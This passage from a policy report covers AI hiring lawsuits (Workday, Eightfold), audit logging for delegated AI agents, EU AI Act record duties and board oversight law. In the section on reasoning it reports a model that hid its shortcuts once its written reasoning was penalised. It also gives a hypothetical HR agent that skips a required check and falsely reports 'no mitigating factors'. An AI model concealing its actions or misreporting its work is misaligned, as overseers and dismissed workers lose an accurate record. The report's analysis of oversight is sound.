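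### Workday's answer and the state of the case

Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools consider only job qualifications, its customers decide whom to reject, and it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Mobley's complaint quotes the company's website, where Workday promised to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Each description suits its audience, as Amazon's two descriptions of its warehouse system did. Both of Workday's descriptions could be accurate if employers choose the settings and the software then applies them.

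Several attempts to end the case have failed. In June 2026 Lin allowed most of the newer claims, including claims under California law by people outside the state, and in July the judge refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, defined by race, sex, age and disability. A Workday witness had testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports.

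Workday has asked the judge to reject those groups and break up the existing age claim. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford to investigate the software over one lost job. The outcome may also depend on the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026 the judge said that evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

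### Kistler v. Eightfold

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in California. The company sells software that scores each applicant from zero to five on how well they fit a job. The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background checks described in the previous section, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove bias.

Job applicants suing Eightfold argue that an applicant's score is a kind of background check. They say the company collects information about people, turns it into a report on their suitability and sells the report to employers, which would make it a consumer reporting agency like the firms that sell credit reports. Applicants would then have a right to know that the report exists, see it and correct mistakes in it. The lawsuit alleges that Eightfold gave them no such chance. It also alleges that the company used data from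 social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), and that it labelled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

If Kistler and Bhaumik win, their case could affect disclosure more than Mobley's. Mobley has to show that the software treated certain groups worse, which requires data on many applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik would need to show only that Eightfold compiled reports and did not follow the procedures. Applicants could then receive their scores before an employer rejected them, when a correction might still save the application.

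Eightfold denies the allegations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide, and does not "scrape social media and the like". In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the act does not apply to software that analyses applicants' information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

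The source of the data could matter a great deal. If Eightfold adds information from elsewhere online, its score resembles an ordinary background check. If it analyses only the CV that the applicant sent to the employer, the employer could say it has simply bought a better way to read CVs. If Eightfold won in that situation, the applicant would have no right under this act to see the score, even though it might be just as decisive.

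A wilful violation of the act can lead to damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, according to the National Law Review. For a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million. That gives lawyers a strong reason to take the case, and Eightfold a much stronger reason to change its practices than a $500 fine would.

### When do employers disclose?

These cases are too few and too different to prove which kind of law works best, but they suggest why Local Law 144 produced so little disclosure. Its duties apply only if an employer judges that its software has enough influence on a decision, so an employer that judges otherwise doesn't have to disclose anything. A better trigger would be a fact that an outsider can check, such as whether the software gave the applicant a score. Kistler and Bhaumik's theory has this advantage because it doesn't depend on how much weight a recruiter gave the score.

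A legislature could also require every large employer to state each year whether software scores its applicants and, if it claims an exemption, why. This would be a small burden for an honest employer, and a false statement is much easier to punish than silence. But New York's layoff notices show that asking every employer is not enough if the question is vague and nobody checks the answers.

Checking compliance requires a regulator that looks for breaches instead of waiting for complaints. The state's auditors found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. States and private lawsuits now matter more, because an executive order of April 2025 directed American federal agencies to give less priority to cases about rules or software that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. Mobley's case relies mainly on that theory.

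Heavy penalties produce disclosure only if someone is likely to impose them, and even then they sometimes fail. Uber let court penalties reach €584,000 without giving two drivers the explanation they had won. For a large company, keeping its methods secret can be worth more than that. A fine that grows with the number of people affected would be harder to treat as a business expense.

Private lawsuits can fill some of the gaps left by regulators, but they usually start with a suspicion. Mobley's clue was a rejection that arrived in the middle of the night. Most applicants get no such clue, and experts cited by Claims Journal think this may be one reason there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software. A short notice to each applicant would make lawsuits more useful, if the applicant can sue. SB 947 will give some California workers a notice and put the burden of proof on their employers,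 but only public officials can sue under it.

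## What record would show who decided?

To prove that a manager, not the software, made a decision, an employer needs a record from the day of the decision. Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam largely because it had no convincing evidence of human review. AI agents make such evidence harder to keep because they often work through a person's own account.

### Signed in as the manager

Suppose the warehouse manager, Helen Marsh, lets an AI agent use her account to handle paperwork. On Friday at five, the agent sends the picker's dismissal letter while she is driving home. The personnel system records this as "17:00, H. Marsh, sent dismissal letter", so anyone who checks the log later will conclude that she sent it.

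Many current systems often log an AI agent's action exactly as they would log the user's own, so the log doesn't show which of them acted, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services. South argues that agents should use delegated authority instead of impersonating users, so that an agent proves it has someone's permission but remains identifiable as a separate actor.

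The difference is in the access token, signed data that a program presents to a service to show what the program is allowed to do. The token contains labelled statements called claims. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person, and a delegated token also has an "act" (actor) claim that identifies the agent.

| | The agent uses Marsh's account | The agent has a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
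| Person ("sub") | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh |
| Agent ("act") | Not recorded | HR agent 7 |
| What the agent may do | Anything Marsh can do | Send one letter to this picker |
| Line in the log | Marsh sent the letter | HR agent 7 sent the letter for Marsh |

The delegated token corrects the log, but it only proves that Marsh gave permission. She may have studied the picker's file for an hour before clicking "allow", or she may have read nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the token records formal authority.

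A long list of permissions can be misleading. South gives the example of an agent that is told once to improve an advertising budget and then makes hundreds of changes within seconds. If it had to ask about each change, the user would soon approve them by reflex. A manager who logged 300 approvals in an afternoon probably stopped reading the requests, though the log may look like a record of close supervision.

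### Passing authority down a chain

An agent can also give parts of its task to other agents. A delegation chain is the sequence by which authority passes from a named person to an AI agent and on to other agents. For the picker's dismissal, it might look like this:

| Who | Who delegated to them | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | The company | Dismiss pickers on her shift |
| HR agent | Helen Marsh | Prepare this picker's dismissal and send the letter |
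| Writing agent | HR agent | Draft the letter, but not send it |
| Payroll agent | HR agent | Calculate this picker's final payment |

Each step of delegation passes on less authority, which security engineers call scope attenuation. If the writing agent held all of Marsh's permissions, it could dismiss ninety people by mistake while drafting. Narrow permissions also make it easier to tell from the log which agent acted, because fewer agents could have taken any given action.

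South describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. An agent can request a narrower token from a central server each time it delegates, which keeps control in one place and makes permissions easier to cancel, but takes time. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets any holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. This suits large networks of agents, but permissions are harder to cancel once copies have spread. A short delay hardly matters when dismissing a worker, so the central server seems the better choice for an employer.

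When one agent gives another a task, it is less obvious whose authority the second agent should use. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether it should be the first agent's, the second's or neither. Suppose the payroll agent may pay anyone in the company. If it uses its own authority whenever the HR agent requests a payment, the HR agent can obtain payments that Marsh herself could not order.

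One solution is to take the intersection. If A is the authority passed down and P is what the receiving agent's own role permits, the agent may do only what is in both:

A ∩ P

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents that includes "authority intersection", which prevents authority from growing as it passes down a chain of agents. The design also includes "trace trees", which preserve the link between an action and its origin when several agents are involved.

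Cancelling permission is harder than granting it. If Marsh learns at 4:55 that the picker's scanner was broken, she needs to stop a letter that another agent may already have permission to send. South calls this problem largely unsolved. Tokens that expire after a fixed time give poor protection because an agent that can send five letters a second could send 3,000 before a ten-minute token expires. A single-use token would allow only one. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorised actions grows with the agent's speed under a time limit but not under a limit on uses. A token for a dismissal should therefore work once, for one named worker.

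### Two histories, one log

Even if the agent has its own name in the log, the log may not show whose instruction it was following. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs cannot in general show this. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a Cisco-owned company that sells log analysis software.

Suppose the HR agent works for both Marsh and the operations director. On Friday morning, one tells it to summarise the week's scores and the other tells it to dismiss pickers below the threshold. The agent does both at the same time.

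| What the log contains | If Marsh ordered the dismissal | If the director ordered the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 HR agent opened the scores | For the director | For Marsh |
| 9:01 HR agent opened the attendance records | For Marsh | For the director |
| 9:02 HR agent wrote a summary | For the director | For Marsh |
| 9:03 HR agent sent the picker's letter | For Marsh | For the director |

The left-hand column is the same in both histories, so nobody can tell from the log who ordered the dismissal.

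The general proof works in the same way. Let E be the set of events in the log, D the set of delegations, and R the relation that assigns each event to the delegation it belongs to. An ordinary log contains E, details such as the time and the tool, and sometimes which event triggered which. It does not contain R. Anyone can therefore choose two different versions of R that fit the same log. If there are two delegations and n events, and each delegation has at least one event, the number of possible assignments is

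2ⁿ − 2

That is 14 for the four lines above and more than a million for a log with twenty lines.

Mishra and Sharad also give an example with six events, which they assign once by trace (a label shared by steps that triggered one another) and once by tool. They say that the results differ, but the two assignments are identical for the events they list. The general proof does not depend on this example.

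The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that the log leaves out the delegation. Investigators might still find the answer by looking for the director's email or asking both managers. But after a dispute has begun, the person who gave the order may have a good reason to deny it.

Mishra and Sharad also used simulated data from 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to test how well an investigator could guess which actions belonged to a delegation. Grouping events by trace typically recovered only 6% of those actions when a task consisted of separate steps in several tools, and 4% when it had many retries. It typically recovered all of them when one trace connected all of a task's steps. The simulations were designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often real companies would fail. The paper's text and tables also disagree on some of the other results.

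### Recording authority as well as actions

Mishra and Sharad propose keeping two graphs, or networks of linked records. The execution graph links each action to the actions it triggered. The authority graph links each delegation to the person or agent it came from. Every action also carries the ID number of its delegation, which connects the two graphs.

In the example, the instruction to dismiss pickers might be number 118 and the instruction to write a summary number 119. The line at 9:03 would then include 118, and the authority graph would show that 118 came from the director. If the HR agent asked another agent to draft the letter, that task would get a new number linked back to 118, so a search for 118 would find both agents' work.

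A session number would not be enough to show who decided, because retries and new agents often start new sessions. The execution graph, which records which actions triggered others, also cannot replace the authority graph, which records who authorized them. The same instruction can lead to actions on different days that did not trigger one another, and a single sequence of actions can involve permissions from two people.

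A program called a gateway, which sits between the agents and their tools, adds these numbers as the actions happen. It also records the time, the person who delegated the task, the agent, the tool and the kind of action. If it can't identify the delegation, it writes "unknown", so investigators can see that the information is missing. In a small test, recording all this added 247 bytes to each record and less than a third of a millisecond to 95% of actions. An agent that took 100,000 actions a day would produce about 25 extra megabytes of records daily.

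The method depends on several assumptions:

- Every action goes through the gateway. A letter that someone sends from another system leaves no record in it.
- The gateway creates the delegation numbers and ties them to a person who has signed in. If agents could supply their own numbers, a faulty agent could attribute its actions to somebody else.
- Agents pass the number on when they delegate a task, or the gateway adds it for them.
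- Nobody has taken control of the gateway or changed the stored records.

If these assumptions hold, an investigator can trace the dismissal to an instruction, but can't tell whether the director intended it. Suppose the director wrote "deal with the low scorers", meaning that the agent should arrange extra training, and the agent dismissed them instead. The dismissal letters would still appear under the director's delegation. The gateway does not need to read instructions or documents, so the company has to store the exact wording of the instruction elsewhere.

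### A record of one dismissal

A decision record is a stored account of one decision, including what the system produced, who reviewed it, what the reviewer saw and what was done. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what should make them intervene and where they can refer a problem.

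The table shows what a decision record for the picker might contain and who would see each part. The entries are hypothetical, and no law described in this report requires all of them.

| Field | Entry for the picker | Worker | Representatives | Board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | PickScore 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output | Recommended dismissal: 74, 76 and 77 items per hour, threshold 80 | Yes | Without his name | Totals | Yes |
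| Instruction and its author | "List anyone below 80 for three weeks", operations director, 2 March | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delegation chain | Marsh to HR agent, for one letter | On appeal | Without names | No | Yes |
| Reviewer | Helen Marsh, shift manager, can reject the recommendation | Yes | Job title | No | Yes |
| What she saw | Weekly averages and attendance; did not open daily rates or scanner repairs | Yes | Without names | Totals | Yes |
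| Time spent | 2 minutes 10 seconds | On appeal | Totals | Totals | Yes |
| Changes made | None | Yes | Totals | Totals | Yes |
| Final action | HR agent sent the letter on 6 November at 17:00 | Yes | Without his name | Totals | Yes |
| Route of appeal | Ana Ruiz, human resources, within 14 days | Yes | Yes | Number and results | Yes |

The list of what Marsh did not open is probably the most useful entry for the picker. He already knows his scanner was broken, and he can now see that she never looked at the repair records. He can appeal on that basis without understanding the software.

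His representatives need individual cases to spot patterns such as the one with the old scanners, but they can usually do this without names. The regulator needs the whole record to check whether the company has correctly described the software's role.

It is harder to decide whether the worker should see how long the review took, because giving every dismissed worker this number could expose managers to harassment. But the picker should receive it if he contests his dismissal, because two minutes is important evidence that nobody seriously reviewed the decision.

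Most of the record could be filled in automatically, and Marsh would need to write only her reasons for any change. The company should also create a record when no human reviewed the case. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows why with a sample log from an agent that answers customers' emails, in which a language model assesses whether the conditions for asking a human have been met. The answer is yes, but if it had been no, a file of human approvals would contain no trace of the case.

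The name of the system also needs checking. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register an agent under one identity and then secretly replace the model behind it. A vendor could also cause confusion by updating its product without telling customers. A different model may make a different recommendation, as Andon Labs found with its late worker. One safeguard is to store a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file does. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the employer has to rely on the vendor for the code.

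### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. For employment systems, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027. The duties are in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) and *Article 26* (European Commission).

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do |
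|---|---|---|
| 12 | The company that provides the AI system | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The same company | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The employer that uses the system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system and monitor how it works, but they do not have to show who made a decision. Article 12 requires logs to name the people who check the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 26 requires an employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but not to log each review. The warehouse could therefore comply with a log that records the recommendation to dismiss the picker but does not mention Marsh.

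Six months is also short for an employment dispute. The Amsterdam drivers waited two years between the first judgment and the appeal, and California requires employers to keep similar data for four years. But the AI Act says the period must suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that records of dismissals should be kept longer. None of the three articles gives workers a right to see the logs.

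Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, but they are late. In October 2025 Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted emergency measures to finish the main AI standards by the last quarter of 2026. The draft on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment only on 28 May 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft.

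The standards on logging and human oversight do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows both still in development, although it includes a finished 2026 standard on quality management. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties, attributes part of the burden on companies to late standards. After a standard is published, the European Commission must review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are presumed to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

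The drafts go slightly further than the law. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, explains that systems should log human interventions, normal operation and automatic safety checks, with user IDs where privacy rules permit. But if "intervention" means that a person changed something, Marsh's two-minute approval might not be logged, and an inspector could not calculate how often or how quickly managers approve recommendations. The final standard could fix this by requiring an entry for every review, including those that change nothing.

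### Reasons that leave things out

Cheng and colleagues want companies to also store an agent's reasoning, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. This text may omit what the model actually did, even though it seems to be the best evidence of why the agent recommended a dismissal.

Google gave an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google accidentally penalised the model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

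This was one accident, so it does not show that models' reasoning is usually misleading. But an employer that buys an AI agent can't easily find out whether something similar happened during its training. A vendor might cause the problem on purpose if its customers want personnel files free of embarrassing remarks. Penalising a model for writing that a picker is too old could teach it to leave out his age while still taking it into account.

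A log of actions is often better evidence than an explanation. Suppose the warehouse tells its HR agent to check the scanner repairs before recommending a dismissal. The agent skips this step and writes that it found "no mitigating factors". The explanation sounds reasonable, but the gateway's log shows that the agent never opened the repair records. If Marsh writes that she studied the whole file, the company can check that against the log too.

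Comparing the agent's stated reasons with its logged actions does not reveal how it weighed the information it opened. If the picker's age appears next to his score, the log shows only that the agent had access to both. An investigator could run the case again with a different age and see whether the recommendation changes. Because an agent can give different answers to the same input, the investigator would need to run each version many times. The test works only if the company has kept the original data and can still run the same model.

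### The chatbot on the manager's phone

Suppose Marsh photographs the picker's file, asks a chatbot on her own phone what to do, and copies its answer into the record as her own reasons. The record shows a detailed explanation by a human, and the company's gateway has recorded nothing unusual. She may have meant well, because she had only forty minutes for the whole list.

Mishra and Sharad argue that people who avoid the gateway still leave a noticeable gap in the log, because investigators can compare the tools it lists with the tools they expected. This could work if an HR agent suddenly stopped using the personnel system, but it would not work here, because nobody expects a log from Marsh's phone. South describes a related problem with agents that operate a web browser. They click the same buttons a person would, so a website can hardly distinguish them from the user.

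The company could reduce this problem by giving managers an approved chatbot inside the personnel system that automatically records its use. A ban without an alternative would probably lead managers to hide what they already do. The company could also ask reviewers to state in the record whether they used any other AI tool. Some would lie, but a false answer is much easier to treat as misconduct than a failure to volunteer the information.

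These measures would not catch everyone, so even a complete record can't prove that a human made the decision. The planted errors described earlier help because they test whether reviewers catch mistakes, whatever tools they use.

### Records that change later

A company could also write the record after a worker complains. Besanson argues that a system should generate its audit trail while it runs, and proposes a check before each action. In the warehouse, the HR agent could not send the letter until the record contained a reviewer, a reason and the time of approval. For every action, an auditor should be able to see which rules applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and what happened next.

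Marsh could satisfy such a check by filling in a box without thinking about the case. Besanson acknowledges a similar limit, that a system can be perfectly auditable against the wrong rules. The proposal has also been tested only on a simulated purchasing task, which is far simpler than deciding whether a dismissal is fair.

Tampering is a separate risk because the employer normally controls the log. Mishra and Sharad recommend storage that reveals changes but leave each company to provide it. A common method is to include a hash of the previous record in each new one. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

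The company could still recalculate every hash after making a change. If it sent the latest hash to a union or regulator each evening, the recipient could later check that nobody had rewritten the log. A hash does not reveal the record behind it, so the recipient would learn nothing about individual workers. This protects a record only from the evening the company sends the hash, so if Marsh entered a false reason that afternoon, the method would preserve the false reason.

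### Watching the reviewers

A system that measures how long Marsh spends on each file is also algorithmic management, with Marsh as the worker. Her employer could use the data to make her work faster, which would make the reviews worse. If it rewarded long reviews instead, she could leave files open while doing something else. South warns more generally that the records needed for an audit can also produce detailed profiles of people's behaviour.

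The company should therefore use these data only to check the quality of reviews. Senior managers could see totals for a site, while individual times would go to an inspector or to a worker who appeals. In Germany, the works council would probably have to agree to the arrangement.

Managers should not be completely anonymous, because an inspector needs to be able to identify one who approves everything. South mentions cryptographic methods that let someone prove a fact, such as having permission, without revealing who they are. These methods could show the picker that an authorised manager had reviewed his case without naming her. But that would make it harder for him to question her, and some proposals would attach a named person to every decision.

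### Why keep evidence against yourself?

Marsh's two minutes would be valuable evidence for the picker's lawyer, so the company's lawyers might prefer not to record them. The incentive is similar to the one in the Workday case, where lawyers advised other companies to run bias tests in a way that keeps the results confidential.

The strength of this incentive depends on who has the burden of proof. An employer whose human reviews of the software's decisions are poor is safer without records if the worker must prove that the software decided. But if the employer must prove that a human decided, missing records hurt its case, as Uber discovered and as Californian employers may find under SB 947.

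Legislators could go further and let courts presume that the software made the decision whenever an employer can't produce a record. Employers with careful reviewers would then benefit from keeping records, and those that rubber-stamp the software's recommendations could no longer gain by not keeping them. An employer should still be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, since honest companies sometimes lose data.

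Privacy law is a better reason to limit what companies keep. A decision record contains personal data about both the picker and Marsh, and data protection law overrides the AI Act's retention rules where the two conflict. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the record once the deadline for legal claims has passed and any open case has ended.

Storing these records would cost very little. Even if each included a megabyte of screenshots, a year's records for the warehouse's 415 recommended dismissals would take up less than half a gigabyte. If a manager spent five extra minutes on each record, that would add about 35 hours a year across the company.

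Connecting the systems would cost more. According to South, existing sign-in standards work well for agents inside one organisation but may be inadequate for agents that operate across several, and no popular standard supports an agent that serves a whole team. A small warehouse with software from three vendors could hardly solve this itself, so it would depend on the vendors to build compatible records into their products.

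Keeping a full record of every decision would also take companies a lot of time. Assigning 90 pickers to five shifts each produces 450 decisions a week, and spending five minutes recording each one would take 37.5 hours, about a full-time job. For such decisions, it would be enough to store the results, the rule that produced them, who set the rule and when it changed. But setting or changing the rule deserves a full record, because it affects every picker at once.

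## How would a company's board know?

Records of decisions like the picker's dismissal normally stay in the personnel system. Directors meet a few times a year and work mostly from papers executives prepare. If those papers leave out the scoring software, the directors may know less about it than the picker, who carries a scanner all day.

### Four small changes

Suppose the warehouse company employs 4,000 pickers and has handed dismissals to software over three years.

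| What changed | Who approved it |
|---|---|
| New scanners began to record every picker's rate | The IT department, when it bought them |
| The software began to recommend dismissals | Nobody, because the feature came with a vendor's update |
| The threshold rose from 76 to 80 items per hour | The operations director |
| An AI agent began to send the letters | A shift manager who wanted to save time |

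None of these changes looks big enough for a board paper, but together they moved real authority over dismissals from managers to software.

Approval limits would not have alerted the board either. Large companies usually limit what each rank may approve, so a shift manager might be able to dismiss a picker or spend $5,000, while anything above $1 million goes to the board. These limits are designed for people making one decision at a time. Suppose the higher threshold doubled dismissals from 206 to 412 a year, and replacing a picker costs $5,000. The operations director's change then costs 206 × $5,000, or $1.03 million a year, but it never reached the board because each dismissal was within a shift manager's limit. A company could close this gap by applying the limit to a rule's expected effect over a year.

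The directors would probably read in their board papers that the company dismissed 412 pickers for low productivity and that output per hour rose by 4%. Both figures would look the same if managers had made every dismissal decision themselves. The executives who write the papers may not know about the vendor's update, and the operations director has little reason to draw attention to the threshold.

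### What directors must do under Delaware law

Most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware, although some are leaving. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that nearly all proposals to move a company's legal home, including Dell's, passed in the first half of 2026. Under Delaware law, the board must manage the company or direct its management. Directors must be natural persons, so a company can't appoint an AI agent to its board.

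Directors may delegate a great deal, but they may not abdicate, which roughly means giving up their power to direct the company. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted a contract that gave a chief executive broad control of the company, and treated an informed decision to delegate as an ordinary use of the board's judgement. The warehouse's board has not abdicated, since it could have the software switched off at any time. But because it did not know about the software, it never made an informed decision to delegate dismissals to it.

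Ignorance can make directors liable under a separate duty of oversight, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid heavily over alleged kickbacks to doctors. According to *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026), directors can breach this duty by failing to set up a reasonable reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it or respond to red flags. Either way, a court must find bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in the Caremark case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

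*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made shareholder claims over board oversight look less hopeless. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim continue. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but following them did not show that the directors had tried to oversee the most important risk in their business.

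Results since then have varied. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors over aircraft safety in 2021 won one of the largest settlements of its kind. Other shareholders sued after a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane in 2024, and Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) report that a judge dismissed all their oversight claims in August 2026. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) describes a September 2025 decision that allowed oversight claims to continue in a case about the drug maker Teligent. These cases rarely reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers may have been the first against a public company's director to do so, in July 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the parties settled on the second day.

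### No Delaware ruling on AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026) that opaque AI systems make internal monitoring harder. They wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI, and none appears to have decided one since, so what follows is prediction.

Suppose the picker's employer pays $50 million to settle a claim that its software discriminated against older workers, and shareholders sue the directors. The directors would probably answer that they received regular reports on employment law, staff turnover and a complaints hotline. Those reports amount to a reporting system, even if none mentioned software. *Marchand* helps the shareholders most where the risk is central to the business. A court might see dismissals as central to a staffing agency but less so to a warehouse.

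Lawyers who advise companies recommend more. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that patchwork oversight by operations staff is not enough, and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera expects courts to ask about procedure, namely whether the directors made a sustained effort to understand what the system did and whether anyone validated and reviewed it. On this view, the warehouse's directors would need to know that the software drew up the dismissal list and that somebody checked the results, but they would not need to understand the code.

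Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers and competent experts, but Matera argues that this does not cover blind reliance. The protection may be weak for a board that hands oversight to an AI system and never reconsiders the arrangement. It is unclear whether a summary written by an AI agent would count as a company record, an officer's report or neither.

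The Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2023, in a case about McDonald's former head of human resources, that executives owe a duty of oversight too. A personnel director might therefore have a duty to tell the board if they knew that managers were signing almost every dismissal the software recommended and saw evidence that the software was breaking the law.

All these duties are owed to the company. If shareholders sue and win, the money normally goes to the company, and the picker with the broken scanner gets nothing.

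### The British comparison

Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. Carelessness can breach this duty, whereas most Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for it. The best-known English case on delegation arose after the trader Nick Leeson ruined Barings, a bank, in 1995 with losses his superiors had not noticed. The High Court held that directors may delegate work, but must keep supervising it and know enough about the business to supervise it.

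In the warehouse example, this would count against directors who had never asked how the company chooses whom to dismiss. But companies seldom sue their own directors, and the Barings ruling was about disqualifying people from running companies. No English court appears to have applied it to decisions made by an AI system.

### A map with a name for every function

British finance has a stricter system. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible because so many people had shared each decision. The Senior Managers Regime has required banks to assign responsibilities to named people since 2016, and it now covers most financial firms.

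Curvestone, a software vendor, summarises the four parts of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regime for senior managers. The FCA approves people for senior roles, and each has a statement of their responsibilities. They must take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their area and must follow conduct rules. Larger firms also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, with a senior manager for every part of the business. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was responsible.

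The regime would do little for a bank clerk dismissed by software, because it exists mainly to protect customers and the financial system, but other employers could copy the map.

Regulators have decided against new AI rules for now. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Mills Review, a 2026 study for the FCA, found the existing framework sound. Curvestone adds that none of the firms the review spoke to wanted a different model of accountability. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reported much the same view from firms. Their agreement is weak evidence that the model works, because the likely alternative was more regulation for them.

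Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026, and in October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) notes that governance and accountability were among the FCA publication's three main subjects. Rundle, in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), complained that the publication shed little light on what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA added in November that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep their legal obligations. That settles who is responsible, but it is still hard to say what "reasonable steps" are for a manager responsible for thousands of decisions that no person at the firm made individually.

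### Adding software to the map

An entry for the picker's software would need to name the decisions it affects, its step on the scale of delegation, the person who can change its rules and the executive responsible for the results. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* warns against moving accountability to the technology team, although it would put one executive in charge of the standards and the inventory. The warning seems right, because if IT became responsible for PickScore, the operations director could set a harsh threshold and blame the system for the dismissals.

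Timing is harder, because the regime works at the pace of people changing jobs. Under rules that the FCA (2026) brought in this April, a firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a stand-in senior manager, who can act in the meantime. A vendor's update can take just an afternoon to turn a system that recommends decisions into one that makes them. An employer would have to amend the map before switching on such a feature, so vendors would have to announce it in advance.

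No regulator outside finance holds a map like this. A labour inspectorate could ask large employers to file one each year so that inspectors would know whom to question. The inspectorate would not have to approve the people named on it.

The evidence that the regime has changed behaviour is weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. Regulators have also punished few senior managers. In one relevant case, the authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurances without checking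 them well enough. The case shows that regulators can hold a named person to account for a vendor's system, but it does not show that this made others more careful.

In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the UK government says it wants to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability strong.

### What investors learn

Shareholders elect the board, so they might ask what it knows. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no rule specifically on AI. But SEC staff said in 2024 that existing requirements can cover AI when the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

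In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, for new guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Under the guidance, companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees it, if at all, and report its effects inside the business separately from its effects on customers.

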